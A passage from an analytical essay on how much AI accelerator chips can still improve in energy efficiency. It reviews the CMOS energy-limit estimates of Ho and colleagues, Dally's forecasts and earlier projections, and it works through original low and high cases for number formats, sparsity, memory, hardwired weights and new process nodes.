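The cheapest way to sell a specialized circuit is to include it in a chip that already sells in the millions. If a new number format adds $50 million to the design cost of a GPU that sells five million units, it costs $10 per unit, so even a modest gain is worthwhile. A startup with the same idea would have to pay for a whole chip and its software. This probably explains why block scaling and 2:4 sparsity reached most users as features of GPUs.

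Designing a custom chip for language models in general makes sense for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips and controls its own software. At lower volumes, a custom chip made on a mature process can still recover its cost if it offers a large gain, but only in work that GPUs do badly.

The limits are tightest for chips built to run a single model. Liu and colleagues estimate an initial cost of $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $69 million for a model with 32 billion weights, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Hardwiring a small model saves less because small models are already cheap to run on GPUs. Hardwiring the largest models saves the most, but developers are also keenest to replace them. At $10,000 per chip, breaking even on Kimi K2 would take 46,200 chips, and its developer has since released Kimi K3.

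## Estimates of how much improvement is left

Published estimates of how much better AI chips can get range from tenfold to a millionfold. They differ mainly in what they hold fixed, and few separate the gains due to design from those due to better transistors.

### The energy limit of digital chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, made the most careful estimate. They calculated the least energy that a 4-bit operation could take on an ordinary digital chip:

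$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the energy of switching transistors, which is the energy per switch times the number of switches. The second is the energy of charging N wires of average length L, where C_L is the capacitance per meter and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew random values from it. The voltage, about 0.7 volts today, could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The length of wire per transistor, about 240 nanometers on an H100, could shrink to between 12.5 and 190 nanometers. An operation could take 30 to 3,000 switches; a bare 4-bit multiplier takes roughly 30.

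The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

The comparison with the H100 makes current chips look closer to the limit than they are. It assumes that a 4-bit operation takes one-sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, a larger saving than real chips achieve. Based on actual peak 4-bit performance, the limit is 470 times the efficiency of a B200 and 240 to 310 times that of Rubin.

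The same formula gives a rough idea of how much design could contribute. With today's wires and voltage, charging one wire takes about 24 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the switching energy of a state-of-the-art transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules. Switching one transistor and charging its wire therefore takes about 65 attojoules. A B200 uses the energy of 1,500 such switches on each 4-bit operation, and Rubin uses that of 800 to 1,000. If designers got this down to 300, Rubin would become about three times as efficient. The remaining factor of 90 or so would have to come from better transistors and wires.

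The limit covers arithmetic circuits but largely leaves out memory reads. It also excludes analog chips, chips that compute inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of their switching energy.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) says that current technology could improve a hundredfold, but it takes that number from Ho and colleagues. It also gives a figure of about a millionfold, which is the improvement needed to reach Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that a circuit releases when it erases a bit. No known way of building chips comes close to that limit.

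Mamaluy and colleagues argue for analog circuits that would use 1 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation, which they say is 100 to 10,000 times better than today's systems. They assume that today's systems use 10 to 100 picojoules, which is far too high for large matrix multiplications, since a B200 uses 0.37 picojoules per 8-bit operation. Compared with the B200, their circuits would be 4 to 370 times better. Nvidia's digital test chip already used about 10 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, though at a very low voltage and with half its inputs at zero.

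### Dally's tenfold gain and the roadmaps

In slides from November 2024, Dally expected a 10-fold improvement from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, and a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient, specialized models. He did not say how he reached these estimates. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said that number formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that there was "room for a bunch of doublings", though these would be harder than earlier ones. He expected diminishing returns from new process nodes.

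Other large numbers are goals. The US Department of Energy's draft *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024) aims for a thousandfold gain in two decades. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) aims for the same gain in one decade, from models and hardware together. If better models supplied a 100-fold gain, which is Dally's upper figure, hardware would need to supply only a tenfold gain to meet that goal.

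Companies' plans up to 2028 rely mostly on more silicon. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Nvidia's Feynman chip, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of transistors, for a total of just over 500 million per square millimeter. Rubin's process fits 224 million, so each layer would be only about 12% denser. Larger packages and stacking could together give a chip 5.7 times as many transistors, but these would also need power and cooling. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, but its peak dense 4-bit throughput per watt is only 1.5 to 1.9 times Blackwell's.

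### Earlier forecasts that can now be checked

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's 2019 projections stopped at 5 nm, but smaller nodes followed. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) instead extrapolated to the physical limits of transistor size. It used data on 1,948 GPUs and predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 32 bits in December 2023, according to a table by Epoch AI. It was the first mainstream AI chip to enter the final range, years before the predicted stop. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is still below that range at 32 bits, but it performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and six times as many at 4 bits. *Predicting GPU performance* deliberately left out tensor cores, which account for most of the gains in AI chips. Its forecast may still prove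 right for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI no longer depends on that. In the paper's online discussion, one of the forecasters expected progress to slow rather than stop, and thought specialization might keep the doubling time at two years or less.

Intel forecast in 2022 that chips would reach 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2030. Such a forecast is almost impossible to check unless it specifies the number format, because the H100 already came within about 1% of that rate in 2022 at 16-bit precision.

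*The pace of progress, 4 years later* reviews a 2021 prediction that AI performance would rise with transistor density. Performance rose so much faster that the prediction was "lost in the noise", partly because designers filled chips with matrix units. The author also acknowledges an error in the opposite direction, having underestimated how serious the lack of progress in on-chip memory would be.

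AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that chips will improve by 1.35 times a year and that their number will grow by 1.65 times a year. It predicted that the average chip made in 2025 would have 1.22 times the H100's performance per area. The B200 is close, at 1.12 times the H100's performance per die with 8-bit numbers. Improvement of 1.35 times a year would bring the average chip to about 1.65 times the H100 in 2026, but Rubin reaches 2.0 times per compute die at 16 bits and 4.4 times at 8 bits. Rubin alone doesn't refute the forecast, which is for the average chip. Part of Rubin's gain comes from packaging, because Nvidia moved its input and output circuits to separate dies to make room for arithmetic.

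Nvidia's specifications also show how much of the recent gain in speed came from design and how much from adding transistors. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and is 4 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic and 8.75 times as fast at 8-bit. Over four years, speed per transistor therefore roughly doubled at 8 bits and fell slightly at 16.

### What each lever has left

The estimates in the rest of this section are original calculations, not published forecasts. They use the earlier example of a B200 that generates text for 32 users with a 100-billion-weight model, now with all numbers stored in 4.5 bits each. Producing one token for each user takes 4.92 joules in total: 3.00 to read the weights, 0.96 to read the conversation data, and 0.96 for arithmetic. Memory outside the processor accounts for 3.41 of these joules.

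In the table, "low" and "high" are the gains from using one lever alone in this example. Larger packages are the exception, because they increase speed but do not reduce energy per token.

| Lever | Gain so far | Low | High | More or better transistors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | 12.5× | 1× | 1.02× | no |
| Number formats | 9–32× | 1× | 1.5× | no |
| Sparsity | 2× advertised, about 1.2× in use | 1× | 1.3× | no |
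| Data movement | 4× | 1.5× | 2.4× | no, but new packaging |
| Fixed weights | not used in GPUs | 2.6× | 3.1× | more, for large models |
| Larger packages (speed) | 2× | 1.7× | 2.5× | more |
| New nodes | 3× | 1.1× | 1.3× | better |

SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* describes 2:4 sparsity as something "which no one uses", and that is only a slight exaggeration.

The figure for past gains in data movement comes from slides published by Stanford, in which high-bandwidth memory uses a quarter of the power per access of ordinary memory modules. SLAC (2023), a US national laboratory, expects directly bonded chips to make connections three times as energy-efficient. In the low case, the energy needed to read outside memory only halves, because the memory itself uses some of it. In the high case, a read takes as little energy as one from today's on-chip cache. The resulting 2.4-fold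 gain is plausible, since *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a simulated system with processing inside the memory that uses up to 2.67 times less energy than a comparable GPU system.

For new nodes, the low case follows an industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues. It expects the spacing of transistor gates to shrink from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037 and the voltage to fall to 0.6. Using the wire term of their formula, that gives

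$$\frac{48}{38}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.6}\right)^2\approx 1.7$$

The high case repeats the factor of 3 that Dally credits to process improvements since 2012. Both cases apply only to energy used on the processor, so the total improves by a factor of just 1.1 to 1.3.

### Why the factors do not multiply

Shortening the weights to 2.5 bits would reduce the energy of reading them by 1.33 joules, a gain of 1.37 times. Hardwiring them would save all 3.00 joules, a gain of 2.56 times. Making outside memory take as little energy to read as the cache would save 2.86 joules, a gain of 2.39 times. The product of the three gains is 8.4.

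The three savings add up to more energy than the chip uses because they overlap. Once the weights are in the wiring, the chip no longer reads them from memory, so shorter weights save no memory energy and more efficient memory helps only with the conversation data. Together, the three changes cut total energy use by a factor of 4.0, to 1.23 joules.

### A low and a high case

The combined cases therefore change the energy budget step by step.

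1. **Weights.** The low programmable case leaves them at 4.5 bits. The high one uses 2.5 bits, which also makes arithmetic 1.3 times as efficient. Hardwiring removes all weight reads, and in the high case simpler multipliers and the absence of instructions make arithmetic 1.5 times as efficient.
2. **Zeros.** The high cases skip half of the multiplications. This saves no storage on the programmable chip, because the indices take up the space.
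3. **Memory.** Reading outside memory takes half as much energy in the low cases and as little as reading the cache in the high ones.
4. **New nodes.** Arithmetic and the cache become 1.7 times as efficient in the low cases and 3 times in the high ones.

The table gives the joules used after each step.

| | Programmable, low | Programmable, high | Hardwired, low | Hardwired, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
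| Start | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Weights | 4.92 | 3.37 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
| Zeros | 4.92 | 2.99 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Memory | 3.21 | 1.09 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| **Gain without new nodes** | **1.5×** | **4.5×** | **3.3×** | **8.4×** |
| New nodes | 2.59 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| **Gain with new nodes** | **1.9×** | **8.1×** | **4.6×** | **17×** |

The high programmable case is hard to believe in full because it assumes that a model works just as well with 2-bit weights, half of them zero. If the model needed 1.5 times as many weights to compensate for the shorter format, the gain without new nodes would fall from 4.5 times to 3.3 times. Dally's factor of 10 is about twice the high case, but if he was counting from 8-bit numbers, the comparable high-case gain would be 8.2 times, which is close to his figure.

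The low hardwired case is close to the earlier estimate that Taalas's HC1 has a three- to fourfold advantage over a B200. But the budget excludes idle power and communication between chips, and a different mix of users and text lengths would change all four results.

Large matrix multiplications, which dominate training, have less to gain from better memory. A chip that switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, halved its arithmetic energy and used no energy to move data would become 2.4 times as efficient.

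### How many years the gains would last

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at 32 bits. Dally's 1,250-fold gain in 12 years, which includes shorter formats and sparsity, equals a doubling every 14 months. The table shows how long the remaining gains could sustain each rate.

| | Gain | Years, doubling every 2.7 years | Years, doubling every 14 months |
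|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable, without new nodes | 1.5–4.5× | 1.7–5.9 | 0.7–2.5 |
| Programmable, with new nodes | 1.9–8.1× | 2.5–8.2 | 1.1–3.5 |
| Hardwired, without new nodes | 3.3–8.4× | 4.6–8.3 | 2.0–3.6 |
| Hardwired, with new nodes | 4.6–17× | 6.0–11 | 2.6–4.8 |

These estimates measure how much improvement is left, not when progress will stop. The timing depends on when new manufacturing nodes arrive, and a 1.7-fold gain by 2037 would be only about 5% a year. Larger packages could raise speed 2.5-fold by 2028, equal to three years of growth at the long-run rate of 36% a year, but power use would rise about as much. Reaching Ho and colleagues' limit of 207 times the H100 would take 21 years at the slower rate of about 29% a year, if transistors and wires improved enough.

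Dally's 10- to 100-fold gain from better models would equal another 9 to 18 years of improvement at the slower rate. The upper end of that range exceeds every case in the table. Hardwired chips would get less of this gain, because each new model needs new masks.
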